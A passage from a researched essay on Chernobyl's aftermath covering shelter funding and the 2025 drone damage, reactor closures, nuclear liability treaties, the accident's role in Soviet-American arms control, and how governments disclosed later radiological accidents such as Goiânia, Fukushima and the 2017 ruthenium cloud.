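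The shelter programme cost €2.1 billion, and more than forty countries contributed, including Russia, China, Kuwait and Ukraine. Altogether the EBRD has raised more than €2.5 billion from other donors for Chernobyl and added over €700 million of its own. It also manages the Nuclear Safety Account, which supports a €400 million store for more than 21,000 used fuel assemblies.

These sums overstate the price of the closures, because somebody had to contain Unit 4 whether or not the other reactors kept running. Countries that had already received its fallout also had their own reasons to help. Under the memorandum, donors secured the closure of reactors they had long wanted shut. Ukraine got help with a clean-up it could not easily have paid for alone, but had to replace the electricity. The last reactor took five years to close, so the promise did not improve safety quickly.

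The European Union could offer membership, which was more valuable than clean-up money. Slovakia, which joined in 2004, had to close two reactors as a condition of membership, according to *The Present and Future of Nuclear Power Globally*. Neither was an RBMK, the design that exploded at Chernobyl, so the EU's demands went beyond removing that design. Lithuania closed its RBMK plant at Ignalina, which had supplied 70% of its electricity.

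A country applying to join the EU had less freedom over reactor closures than the Convention on Nuclear Safety gave its members. But the EU could use this pressure only on countries that wanted to join, so it had no similar leverage over Russia.

### The hole in the new shelter

On 14 February 2025 a Russian drone carrying explosives hit the arch. It tore a 15-square-metre hole through the inner and outer cladding, damaged about 200 square metres of panels, and affected the main crane and the ventilation. Radiation stayed within acceptable limits, but the arch is no longer airtight and its steel may corrode. The EBRD estimates that repairs will cost at least €500 million and thinks the arch must be fully working again by 2030 to last its planned 100 years.

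At a conference in April 2026 marking the fortieth anniversary of the accident, Ukraine and its partners agreed to open a special account for repairs to the Chornobyl confinement. Ukrinform's *Ukraine signs deal to open special fund for Chornobyl Confinement restoration* quotes the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, as saying that agreements so far would provide €100 million. The plant's operator, Chornobyl NPP, signed an agreement for a first grant of €30 million to prepare for the work.

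Donors pledged more money in the autumn. *G7 pledges 260 million euros to repair Chornobyl's shield* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that the G7 planned to cover about half the bill. At a conference in Paris on 9 November, 14 countries and international organisations pledged €303 million, according to the EBRD (2026). That total probably includes the G7's money, so donors were still well short of the minimum. Russia had helped pay for the original arch, but it is not among the donors to the repair account.

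### Countries that gave up nuclear power

Italy reacted most strongly, shutting all four of its nuclear plants and banning new ones after a referendum in 1987. In a Polish referendum in 1990, 86% of voters opposed nuclear power. The Swiss voted that same year to build no new plants for ten years but kept the ones they had. Finland halted its plans for a new reactor but was building one by 2005, as Csereklyei (2013) notes in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*.

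After Three Mile Island, a referendum in Sweden led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but the government still let new plants load their fuel. Heavy fallout from Chernobyl then fell on the country. Despite immense public pressure to speed up the phase-out, the governing parties decided not to.

Public support for nuclear power also fell sharply in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, but Hinderstein points out that phase-outs took hold there only after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Germany had decided on a phase-out in 2000 and later let its reactors run longer, but the government reversed that extension after Fukushima. Chernobyl may have contributed to these decisions, but it had happened 25 years before Fukushima, which was the more immediate cause.

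Governments took all these decisions separately. Italy gave up its entire nuclear power industry, which is more than the 1986 conventions required of any country, but no other country had to close a reactor in return. Voters can turn against a technology without a treaty, so an accident can lead to a good deal of restraint without much cooperation.

### Did Chernobyl stop new reactors?

The number of new plants fell steeply. According to The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built?* (2016), 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the accident and 194 in the 30 years after it. *Meltdown*, an article critical of the industry, reports that about 160 reactors were under construction in April 1986 and 34 by the winter of 1996. The number fell because many of those reactors went into service and companies started few new ones.

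But the decline had begun before Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates it to 1975. The oil crisis of 1973–74 had pushed up inflation and interest rates, which hurts nuclear power badly because most of its cost comes before a plant sells any electricity. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than planners had assumed. In the United States, 40% of reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island, according to an article that Koomey summarises in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*. Simply comparing the years before and after 1986 therefore overstates Chernobyl's effect.

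CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), which Just Security published in full, warns that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as accidents turned people against nuclear power. According to the article, countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before.

The figure probably comes from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. His *Nuclear Inertia* (2011) uses IAEA records to list every nuclear power plant built between 1965 and 2000, together with nearly 75 accidents. His *Splitting Atoms* (2011) uses data on 123 countries to test what made a country more or less likely to build a plant. It uses a logit model, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with several factors at once. The factors included economic development, energy security, nuclear weapons and the supply of technology, with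 separate indicators for Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Both accidents substantially reduced the probability of construction, especially in democracies and in countries that had not yet invested in nuclear power.

This large percentage is a relative drop. A country's chance of starting a plant could fall by 90%, from 2% to 0.2%, even though it would probably not have built one anyway. Most of the 123 countries had no nuclear power, so their chances were low to begin with. Chernobyl's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes at about the same time, because the accident happened in the same year for every country. If something missing from the model also discouraged builders in the late 1980s, the estimate for Chernobyl may include that effect.

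Fuhrmann's conclusions were more moderate than the percentage suggests. Soon after Fukushima, he thought it might be premature to expect a large worldwide cut in nuclear power. He argued that countries with a nuclear industry would probably keep building reactors, while far fewer new countries would join them.

Csereklyei instead measured how much reactor capacity was under construction in 31 countries each year from 1965 to 2009. She also found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, but unlike Fuhrmann she found no such effect for Three Mile Island. Countries that were already building tended to continue, and in some regions the effect of Chernobyl wore off after ten years or more. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that Chernobyl had an effect of its own, but they don't justify treating 90% as a precise measure of how much an accident holds back a technology.

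In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that the growth of nuclear power fell immediately after Chernobyl and stayed lower, mostly in democracies. They don't think public fear was the only cause. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more to congressional candidates after Chernobyl. Politicians who received more of this money tended to cast more votes against nuclear power, but only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They did not speak more about other public safety issues, so a general concern for safety is unlikely to explain the change.

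This evidence doesn't show how much the lobbying mattered, because fossil fuel companies may have given money to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. But the accident plausibly gave the nuclear industry's competitors a much better argument, which would help explain why fear had more effect on construction in some countries than in others.

Stopping new plants did not always make people safer. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that older plants had more accidents. Countries also burned more fossil fuel than they otherwise would have. The researchers estimate that the resulting air pollution led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, though they warn against taking this number literally. They could not calculate how many lives the world saved by not building plants that might have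 had accidents.

The nuclear industry survived Chernobyl. In 2026, more than 400 reactors were operating in 31 countries and about 70 more were under construction, according to 2 News' *Chernobyl Nuclear Revival*.

### Who compensated the victims?

Farmers across Europe lost milk and crops to the fallout, but no foreign government obtained compensation from the Soviet Union. Two treaties on liability for nuclear accidents existed in 1986, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither. The Paris Convention covered mainly western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 was open to countries everywhere. Both make the operator of a plant pay for damage even if nobody can prove it was at fault. In return, they allow a limit on how much it must pay.

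Other governments could have made claims under general international law, but it was unclear whether a state had to pay for damage it had not intended. The Soviet Union denied that the release had harmed other countries, and no court could hear a case against it without its consent. Governments with reactors of their own also had a reason to be cautious, because a successful claim might set a precedent for claims against them if one of their reactors had an accident.

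In 1988 governments adopted a Joint Protocol linking the Paris and Vienna conventions. Until then, each treaty mainly protected people in its own member countries. If both countries have joined the protocol, someone in a Paris country can claim compensation for an accident in a Vienna country, and vice versa.

Two more treaties followed in 1997. A protocol to the Vienna Convention raised the lowest permitted limit on an operator's liability from $5 million, at 1963 values, to about $400 million. It also gave people 30 years instead of ten to claim for injuries, which matters because radiation can cause cancer decades later. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation created a system for member governments to add public money after an accident, but it did not come into force until 2015.

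Even the new minimum is tiny compared with the damage at Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues cite $68 billion for the emergency response and decontamination, and Hinderstein puts total spending on clean-up and compensation at nearly a trillion dollars. A $400 million payment would cover less than 1% of the lower figure. These limits also make nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Csereklyei cites research arguing that nobody can calculate its true cost unless operators have to insure against the full damage.

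The former Soviet republics paid most of the cost. Belarus received about 70% of the fallout, though the plant was in Ukraine and was run from Moscow. Belarus spent 22% of its national budget on dealing with the consequences in 1991, and still spent 6% in 2002. Ukraine spent between 5% and 7% of its budget in the mid-2000s.

Some countries with nuclear reactors still haven't fully joined the liability treaties. Russia joined the 1963 Vienna Convention in 2005, but by 2024 it had not joined either of the 1997 treaties. China and South Korea had joined none of the liability treaties. If a Chinese reactor contaminated a neighbouring country, the victims would have little more treaty protection than Swedish farmers had in 1986.

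## Did Chernobyl lead the superpowers to limit their nuclear weapons?

In December 1987, twenty months after the accident, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty went much further than anything governments had agreed about reactors, because both sides gave up weapons they had already built, about 2,700 missiles in total. Deeper cuts followed, from a peak of about 60,000 Soviet and American warheads in 1986 to about 8,000 in 2018, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (2026).

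Chernobyl probably played only a small part in the superpowers' decisions to limit their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the accident. When he and his advisers argued for cuts in private, they talked mostly about money, American missile defence and American politics. The accident's effect on nuclear testing was clearer but lasted less than a year.

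### Plans from before the accident

On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. When the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1958, the Americans joined after five months, and the talks that followed led to the 1963 treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. But this time President Reagan's administration refused to join because, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2021), it wanted to keep developing new types of weapon. The administration suggested that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and so was giving up very little.

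On 15 January 1986, three months before Chernobyl, Gorbachev proposed that all countries give up their nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first stage, the superpowers would halve their long-range weapons and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe. The proposal contained the main ideas of the INF Treaty and of the 1991 treaty that limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads.

Gorbachev's 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons came from the Soviet military. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, report that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had a small group working on it by the spring of 1985. The group held it back until Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva that November. Some members did not expect the Americans to accept it, but if they did, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in tanks and troops.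 Soviet participants still disagree about how the plan began, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), but Gorbachev took it more seriously than its drafters did.

Soviet planners also knew about the danger of fallout long before Chernobyl. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that most soldiers advancing across a nuclear battlefield in Europe would die of radiation poisoning.

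Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons too. He wrote in his diary that it would be hard to explain rejecting Gorbachev's plan, and his secretary of state, George Shultz, told sceptical officials that the president thought abolition was "a hell of a good idea". Most of those officials and nearly all of America's allies opposed it. Reagan's reply in February 1986 dealt only with medium-range missiles.

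The other obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield based partly in space. Soviet leaders feared it would let the United States strike first and then stop whatever the Soviet Union fired back.

### The test moratorium

By March 1986 Gorbachev was ready to end the moratorium on nuclear testing. At a small meeting on 24 March, recorded in the Gorbachev Foundation's *Узкое совещание у М.С. Горбачева по поводу выхода из моратория*, he said that the Americans were forcing him to end it. He planned to announce this on television, wait a while before testing, and offer to return to the moratorium whenever the United States halted its tests. On 10 April the United States tested a weapon in Nevada. The next day the Soviet government declared itself free to test again, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*.

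Chernobyl exploded fifteen days later, before any Soviet test had taken place. In his television address of 14 May, Gorbachev extended the moratorium to 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. In the Russian text, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)* (1986), he linked the moratorium to the accident, saying the government had extended it at a time when people were paying more attention to nuclear questions. He also repeated an earlier offer to meet Reagan at once and agree on a test ban, and suggested Hiroshima as a possible place.

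The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing is the best evidence that Chernobyl changed a decision about nuclear weapons. The Soviet government had announced the end of the moratorium in April and restored it in May, and Gorbachev mentioned the new circumstances when he explained why. But he had left open the option of continuing the moratorium, so he might have extended it even without the accident.

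Gorbachev's motives are less clear. In *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*, The Christian Science Monitor quoted a Western diplomat who called the speech "a rather naked attempt to take propaganda advantage" of the accident. Gorbachev had certainly thought about publicity, since he told the March meeting that the moratorium had brought a large political gain. But the accident may also have frightened him, and he could have believed what he said about radiation while knowing that it helped his case.

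Other people were also pressing Gorbachev to keep the moratorium. The historian Matthew Evangelista, whom Zubok quotes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, credits the international disarmament movement with the original idea for the moratorium, and especially with its continuation after the Americans refused to join. Gorbachev's scientific advisers knew many of the Western scientists in this movement.

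In August Gorbachev extended the moratorium again, to 1 January 1987. American analysts who monitored the Soviet media for FBIS (1986) saw signs that he needed to rally support for this at home. The State Department repeated that a moratorium was not in America's security interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986). In December the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. Its statement, as reported in Papers Past's *Soviet N-tests to resume*, reflected the armed forces' concern that the political benefits no longer outweighed the military disadvantages. The moratorium ended in February, so Chernobyl added at most about nine months without Soviet tests.

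A smaller accident may have done more than Chernobyl to stop nuclear testing. In 1989 radioactive material escaped from an underground test in Kazakhstan, and von Hippel describes the mass protests that followed. Testing there ended that year. Gorbachev declared a new moratorium in October 1991, and in 1992 Congress responded by voting to end American tests. The weapons programme itself had caused the leak, so protesters could demand an end to the activity that had harmed them, whereas after Chernobyl Gorbachev had to use an accident at a power station to argue against nuclear weapons.

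### What Gorbachev said at the time

On 5 June 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that one or two more accidents like Chernobyl would be "worse than from a total nuclear war". Chernyaev's notes, in *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*, show that he was complaining about irresponsible officials and the cost of the disaster, which had already reached 1.8 billion roubles in lost production and about 2 billion in spending at the site. In these notes he demands order at power stations and does not mention disarmament. Historians often quote the remark, and the National Security Archive takes it as a sign that he was connecting the accident with the danger of nuclear weapons. The remark shows how badly the accident had shaken him, but not that it changed his weapons policy.

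At the Politburo's July session on the accident, Gorbachev complained that "nothing was ready", neither civil defence nor the medical services. Chernyaev recorded him saying that there were not even enough dosimeters, which measure people's exposure to radiation. Gorbachev was talking about the safety of power stations at this point, but he may well have concluded that a country that could not cope with one burning reactor had little hope of coping with a nuclear war.

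Gorbachev publicly linked Chernobyl to nuclear weapons on 14 May, saying that the world's nuclear arsenals contained thousands of catastrophes far worse than the accident. But he also said at the time that Chernobyl had strengthened his government's belief in the foreign policy it had already adopted in February.

The accident may also have given Gorbachev a new argument. That summer he told Richard Nixon, the former American president, that a weak country could explode all its nuclear weapons on its own territory and slowly kill its enemy too. If so, building more weapons than the other side would not make a country safer. Zubok says Gorbachev was trying out this argument after Chernobyl, which seems plausible because fallout had just crossed Europe. But scientists had already warned that a nuclear war could cool the whole planet, causing a "nuclear winter", and Gorbachev said in 1994 that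 he knew about this research when he took office.

### What he and others said later

The strongest statements about Chernobyl and disarmament come from memoirs and interviews. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, later said the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Gorbachev (2006), writing for the accident's twentieth anniversary, said Chernobyl had opened his eyes "like nothing else", and that a single SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, could contain a hundred Chernobyls.

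In the same article, however, he rejected the idea that the cost of the clean-up had forced him to stop the arms race, and pointed to his proposal of January 1986. This is believable, partly because it weakens his dramatic account of the accident as a turning point. It also fits the records, which show that in March 1986, a month before the explosion, he told the small meeting on the moratorium that defence must not ruin the country any further. The clean-up then added to a burden he already wanted to reduce. Other parts of the article are less reliable, such as his denial that the Politburo had concealed information about the disaster.

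The Washington Post gives a different explanation, based on Gorbachev's memoirs. It says that learning about the faulty reactor made him distrust the secretive military industries and their technical claims, which helped to "solidify his commitment to arms control". This is plausible, since the ministry responsible for the reactor also made nuclear weapons, and records from July 1986 show that he was angry with its leaders. But the evidence that this anger affected his decisions about missiles dates from later.

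### Inspections at Stockholm and the Reykjavik summit

Zubok, a historian who uses Soviet records, gives Chernobyl a larger role. He writes that Gorbachev was torn between the old nuclear doctrine and his wish to abolish the weapons, and that the accident "forced his hand". In his account, the first result came in September 1986, when the Soviet Union agreed for the first time, at a conference in Stockholm, to on-site inspections of conventional forces.

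The Stockholm Document required European and North American governments to announce large military exercises in advance and let foreign inspectors check them, but it did not require them to give up any troops or tanks. It still mattered for nuclear weapons because the INF Treaty later depended on inspections that earlier Soviet governments would have refused.

There are good reasons to think Chernobyl made it harder for the Soviet Union to refuse inspections. The Soviet government had said nothing about the burning reactor for almost three days, so it could hardly expect others to take its word about missiles. On 6 May White House staff told American government broadcasters to use the accident as an example of why arms agreements needed verification. But the Soviet Union was already becoming more open to inspection before the accident. In October 1985, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic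 Scientists, it had offered to allow monitoring at its nuclear test site. Zubok's argument about Stockholm depends on the order of events, since he cites no document in which a Soviet leader gave the accident as a reason for accepting inspections.

In August Gorbachev suggested an emergency summit with Reagan, and they met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons, including the heavy missiles the Americans feared most. He also stopped demanding that British and French weapons count in the totals. The two leaders then discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep SDI tests out of space for at least ten years, and Reagan refused.

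Before the summit, Gorbachev had to persuade his colleagues to support these concessions. He told them a new arms race would be one "we will lose", because the Soviet economy was already at its limit. He gave this reason at the time of the decision, and it concerned money and SDI rather than radiation.

Post Alley's *Forty Years Ago this week* (2026), by a former Moscow correspondent, argues that the Soviet handling of Chernobyl damaged the chances of abolishing nuclear weapons. The argument has some merit, because *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) concludes that a deal would have required "an exceptional level" of trust, and the cover-up had given Americans another reason for distrust. But Reagan and Gorbachev came closest to abolition six months after the accident, and they failed to agree because of a missile shield that Reagan had wanted since 1983. He would probably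 have defended it just as stubbornly without Chernobyl.

### The INF Treaty

At Reykjavik Gorbachev had insisted on a single package covering medium-range missiles, long-range weapons and SDI, but in February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had persuaded him in a memo, arguing mainly from American politics. Reagan would leave office in less than two years, so Gorbachev needed one treaty soon if he hoped to get a larger one before then. Soviet scientists had also convinced him that SDI was unlikely to work.

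In November 1981, more than four years before Chernobyl, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its medium-range missiles. The accident cannot explain that offer, so the question is whether it helped persuade the Soviet government to accept similar terms six years later.

The treaty required much larger sacrifices from the Soviet Union:

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
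|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range | 957 | 169 |

The Soviet total included 239 new Oka missiles, which had a tested range of 400 km, below the treaty's minimum. The military bitterly opposed giving them up. In May 1987 a West German teenager flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defence minister and many other senior officers. This helped him overcome opposition to the treaty, and the incident's influence is much easier to trace than Chernobyl's.

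Savranskaya and Blanton do not mention Chernobyl in their account of the INF Treaty. Neither does von Hippel, who credits Gorbachev, Reagan and the Western protest movements with the cuts. Historians can overlook a cause, especially one that affected a leader's feelings rather than his negotiating instructions. But Savranskaya's omission is striking because she has also edited two collections of documents on the accident.

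### How Washington read the moment

On 7 May 1986 Jack Matlock, the White House's chief adviser on the Soviet Union, sent a secret memo to John Poindexter, the national security adviser. The full text is in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron May 1986 (1)*. Matlock wrote that before Chernobyl, Gorbachev had been winning over the European public with one peace proposal after another while Reagan always seemed to say no, but that the Soviet handling of the accident had set this campaign back dramatically. He warned that within a few months people might turn against everything nuclear, including American weapons, unless the administration moved quickly to lead public opinion.

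Matlock therefore recommended a public campaign with "dramatic proposals" that could be "largely repackaging". Reagan could restate his position on long-range missiles in simpler language without mentioning that it was old. Gorbachev should get cosmetic concessions that he could present at home as achievements. Matlock advised against attacking the Soviet Union too openly over Chernobyl, since this might offend Europeans and make Gorbachev less willing to negotiate, but he thought there were ways to "capitalize on this indirectly".

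Some of Matlock's ideas went beyond publicity. He suggested a temporary halt to both nuclear and missile tests, and attached an outline of an American plan for abolishing nuclear weapons. He also proposed negotiating international safety standards for power stations, with a system to monitor them. The United States later opposed such binding standards. On medium-range missiles, he advised keeping the existing American position. Poindexter had asked him for possible trade-offs before leaving for the G7 summit in Tokyo. Matlock called some of his own suggestions "relatively off the wall".

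After Gorbachev's 14 May speech, the administration was willing to discuss duties to report accidents but would not stop its own nuclear tests. His ideas on reactor safety deserved "the most serious consideration", according to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1986). But officials dismissed his offer of a summit and test ban as propaganda, and one called his mention of Hiroshima a cheap shot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials View Speech as Propaganda*. The administration did not change its mind about testing before Reykjavik. Shultz told Reagan they would convince Gorbachev of the wisdom of the American "step-by-step approach" to testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*.

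Chernobyl contributed to the closure of an American military reactor, the N Reactor at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium for weapons. Like the Chernobyl reactors, it had a graphite core cooled by water and lacked full containment. After the accident, the Department of Energy ordered safety reviews, shut the reactor for improvements in January 1987 and never restarted it. The United States already had a large stock of plutonium, so it could close the reactor without giving up any warheads.

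### Cause or reinforcement?

Chernobyl caused a decision if Soviet leaders would have chosen differently without it, and only reinforced the decision if they would have made much the same choice anyway, perhaps later or with less conviction. To tell which happened, historians need to find a Soviet position that changed after April 1986 and a record from the time in which someone gives the accident as the reason.

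The extension of the test moratorium comes closest to meeting this standard. For Stockholm, the most useful evidence would be the Soviet delegation's instructions from before and after the explosion. For the INF Treaty, it would help to know whether any generals dropped their opposition because of what they saw during the clean-up. Akhromeyev is an obvious person to check, since he reported to the Politburo's Operational Group on the army's work at the plant. But he had drafted the abolition plan before the accident, and he still fought to keep the Oka afterwards.

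Zubok thinks Chernobyl turned disarmament from a way of improving relations with the West into a moral duty for Soviet leaders. But even he puts more weight on Gorbachev's desire to reform his country and his almost messianic belief in a new kind of politics. This seems about right for the missile treaties. Gorbachev already wanted deep cuts, and the accident probably made him more determined and gave him a better way to explain them. The archives of the Soviet General Staff are still closed to researchers and may contain evidence of a larger effect.

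## Have governments reported later accidents when silence suited them?

A government that would rather keep an accident quiet may still disclose it because a treaty requires disclosure, because other countries can measure the radioactivity, or because it expects to benefit from openness. In the best-known cases since 1986, measurement and self-interest explain most of what governments disclosed. It is hard to find a case in which a government clearly disclosed an accident because a treaty required it.

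| Event | Who noticed it | Who told other countries, and when | Did the duty to notify apply? | What the IAEA could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the Soviet submarine K-219, October 1986 | The crew; American forces watched the rescue | The Soviet government, within about a day | No, the treaty was not yet in force | Receive the Soviet report |
| Abandoned caesium source in Goiânia, Brazil, 1987 | A local doctor and a physicist | Brazil, soon after the discovery | No, the serious contamination was local | Arrange doctors and equipment |
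| Fukushima, Japan, March 2011 | The operator; television viewers saw the explosions | Japan, within hours, but with gaps | Yes | Pass on Japan's reports and send experts with its consent |
| Ruthenium-106 cloud over Europe, 2017 | European air-monitoring laboratories | No government admitted being the source | Doubtful, since doses abroad were harmless | Collect measurements and question its members |
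| Explosion at Nyonoksa, Russia, August 2019 | City officials nearby; foreign sensors detected the blast | Russia, in stages, through public statements | Probably not, since at most traces crossed a border | Ask for information, but not inspect |
| Occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant, from March 2022 | Ukraine, and later the IAEA's own team | Ukraine, the same day | Not so far, since nothing significant has escaped | Keep observers there and arrange local ceasefires |

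### K-219 and Goiânia

A week after governments adopted the two conventions, fuel leaked into a missile tube on the submarine K-219 and exploded. The submarine was in the Atlantic near Bermuda, carrying about 30 nuclear warheads. The blast and fire killed three men, and a fourth, Sergei Preminin, died after staying behind to shut down the reactors by hand.

Gorbachev sent Reagan a message two hours before TASS reported the fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986). Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1986), "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The entry records the call on 4 October, but the National Security Archive (2016) dates Washington's first notice to 3 October, the day of the explosion.

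The submarine sank on 6 October, and the Soviet leadership met the same day. In the working record of the Politburo of the CC CPSU (1986), Gorbachev tells his colleagues that their quick reaction "had its result", because Reagan had thanked them and offered help. The Politburo agreed to inform the Americans, the allied states, the IAEA and the Soviet public.

They still played down the risk of contamination in the statement. Gorbachev first suggested saying that experts saw a possibility of contamination at great depth, then preferred to say only that they were studying the consequences. The head of the navy told the meeting that corrosion would slowly release radioactive material on the seabed, though it would not reach the surface. By the end, Gorbachev wanted the statement to rule out contamination altogether.

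The Soviet government had never before reported an accident of this kind so promptly, and no treaty required it to. But it could hardly have kept the accident secret, because American aircraft were in the area. The Reykjavik summit was also only days away, and Western diplomats thought the Kremlin wanted to avoid a quarrel before it. The National Security Archive attributes the prompt report to both the summit and the lesson of Chernobyl, which seems right.

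A private clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved out of its building around the end of 1985 and negligently left behind a radiotherapy machine containing caesium-137. In September 1987 two people took the source home for scrap and broke it open. A junkyard owner noticed that the powder glowed blue in the dark, and friends and relatives took pieces home. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) records four deaths. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found radioactive material on or in the bodies of 249.

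One of the people exposed suspected the capsule and took what was left of it to the city's health department. On 28 September a doctor recognised the signs of radiation sickness, and the next day a physicist measured high radiation and alerted the authorities, according to the IAEA. Brazil then informed the agency and asked for help under the Assistance Convention, which was the first test of the agency's role under that treaty.

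Disclosing the accident cut sales of farm produce and cloth from the surrounding state by a quarter. But Brazil's government needed to find everyone who had touched the powder, and it could not do that quietly. The treaty gave it a ready way to ask for foreign doctors and equipment. Brazil's nuclear commission could already do most of the work, partly because an earlier IAEA programme had helped it build laboratories and train a physician for such accidents. The commission later complained that customs rules made it hard to bring equipment in and out, and asked international organisations to keep a list of what was available.

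### Japan in March 2011

Japan could not have hidden the Fukushima accident, because television cameras filmed the reactor buildings exploding. Its nuclear regulator was in contact with the IAEA within hours of the earthquake, so Japan quickly met the treaty's first requirement, but it was much slower to provide details. In the first week, Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat who then headed the IAEA, publicly asked for faster and fuller information and flew to Tokyo to press for it.

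The worst delay affected people in Japan. A government computer system, SPEEDI, forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material. Officials gave its forecasts to American forces on 14 March but did not publish them until 23 March. Meanwhile, some residents of the town of Namie had fled north-west, the same direction as the heaviest fallout. Officials argued that the forecasts were unreliable because nobody knew how much the reactors were releasing. That did weaken the forecasts, but they could still indicate the wind's direction, which those residents needed to know.

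Japan also rated the accident at 5 on the international scale for most of the first month, and raised it to 7, the level of Chernobyl, only on 12 April. The operator did not acknowledge until May that fuel had melted down in three reactors. In 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

Fukushima is the only case in the table where the duty to notify plainly applied and the government notified. The treaty may have made the first contact easier, because the agency already knew whom to call, but Japan would almost certainly have announced the emergency without it. The treaty was more likely to matter in the following days, when Japan had forecasts and measurements that others could not easily get, but information came late during that period.

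### How scientists traced the ruthenium

European countries monitor radiation in two main ways. Automatic stations measure the overall level continuously and raise an alarm if it jumps, but they miss faint traces. To detect these, laboratories pump large volumes of air through filters, often for several days at a time, and identify the isotopes they catch. The laboratories compare unusual findings through an informal network called the Ring of Five.

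Around the start of October 2017, air filters in many countries caught ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope. The amounts were far too small to hurt anyone in Europe, but the isotope does not occur in nature, so somebody had released it.

The laboratories found almost nothing but ruthenium on their filters, whereas a damaged reactor would have released iodine and caesium as well. This pointed to a plant that dissolves used nuclear fuel or separates isotopes from it, where ruthenium can turn into a gas and escape without the other elements. A few samples also held traces of ruthenium-103, half of which decays every 39 days, so the fuel must have left its reactor fairly recently.

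Scientists then used wind models to narrow down the place. With weather records from that autumn, they can simulate a release from any point in Europe or Russia and calculate when the cloud would have reached each station. They can rule out a point if the simulated cloud arrives on the wrong day or passes over stations that measured nothing. They estimate the size of the release by scaling the simulated cloud until it matches the concentrations on the filters. In November IRSN, the French radiation safety institute, concluded that the source most probably lay between the Volga and the Urals. It estimated a release of 100 to 300 terabecquerels, hundreds of times less radioactivity than the caesium-137 from Chernobyl.

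This method identifies only a region. The most likely site within it was Mayak, a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals where the 1957 Kyshtym explosion happened. Olivier Masson of IRSN and a large group of European colleagues later pooled more than a thousand measurements and also pointed to the southern Urals. They suggested the release might be linked to Mayak's contract to make a strong cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy. Making the source required unusually fresh fuel.

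Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, denied any accident at its plants. Yet in November the Russian weather service published readings from Argayash, near Mayak, at nearly a thousand times the previous month's level. That multiple exaggerates the severity because the earlier level was close to zero, but the readings fitted the foreign models. A Russian commission cleared Mayak and raised the possibility that a satellite had burned up in the atmosphere. The IAEA found no record of a satellite coming down that could explain the readings. The agency had collected measurements from dozens of countries, but none admitted being the source, and it had no power to inspect Mayak.

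Foreign scientists had therefore worked out roughly where and when the ruthenium was released, and how much, but Russia still admitted nothing. In 1986 other governments urgently needed Soviet information because the reactor was still burning. The ruthenium cloud had largely gone before most people heard of it, so foreign governments had little reason to press Russia for information. IRSN thought an accident of this size in France would have required protective measures within a few kilometres of the plant. The people who most needed a warning were therefore probably Russians, and the notification treaty does not require a government to warn its own citizens.

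### Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five Rosatom employees. The defence ministry at first reported two deaths in a rocket engine test and said that radiation levels were normal. Officials in nearby Severodvinsk had reported on the city's website that radiation rose briefly, but the notice soon disappeared. Two days after the explosion, Rosatom admitted that the test had involved a radioactive power source.

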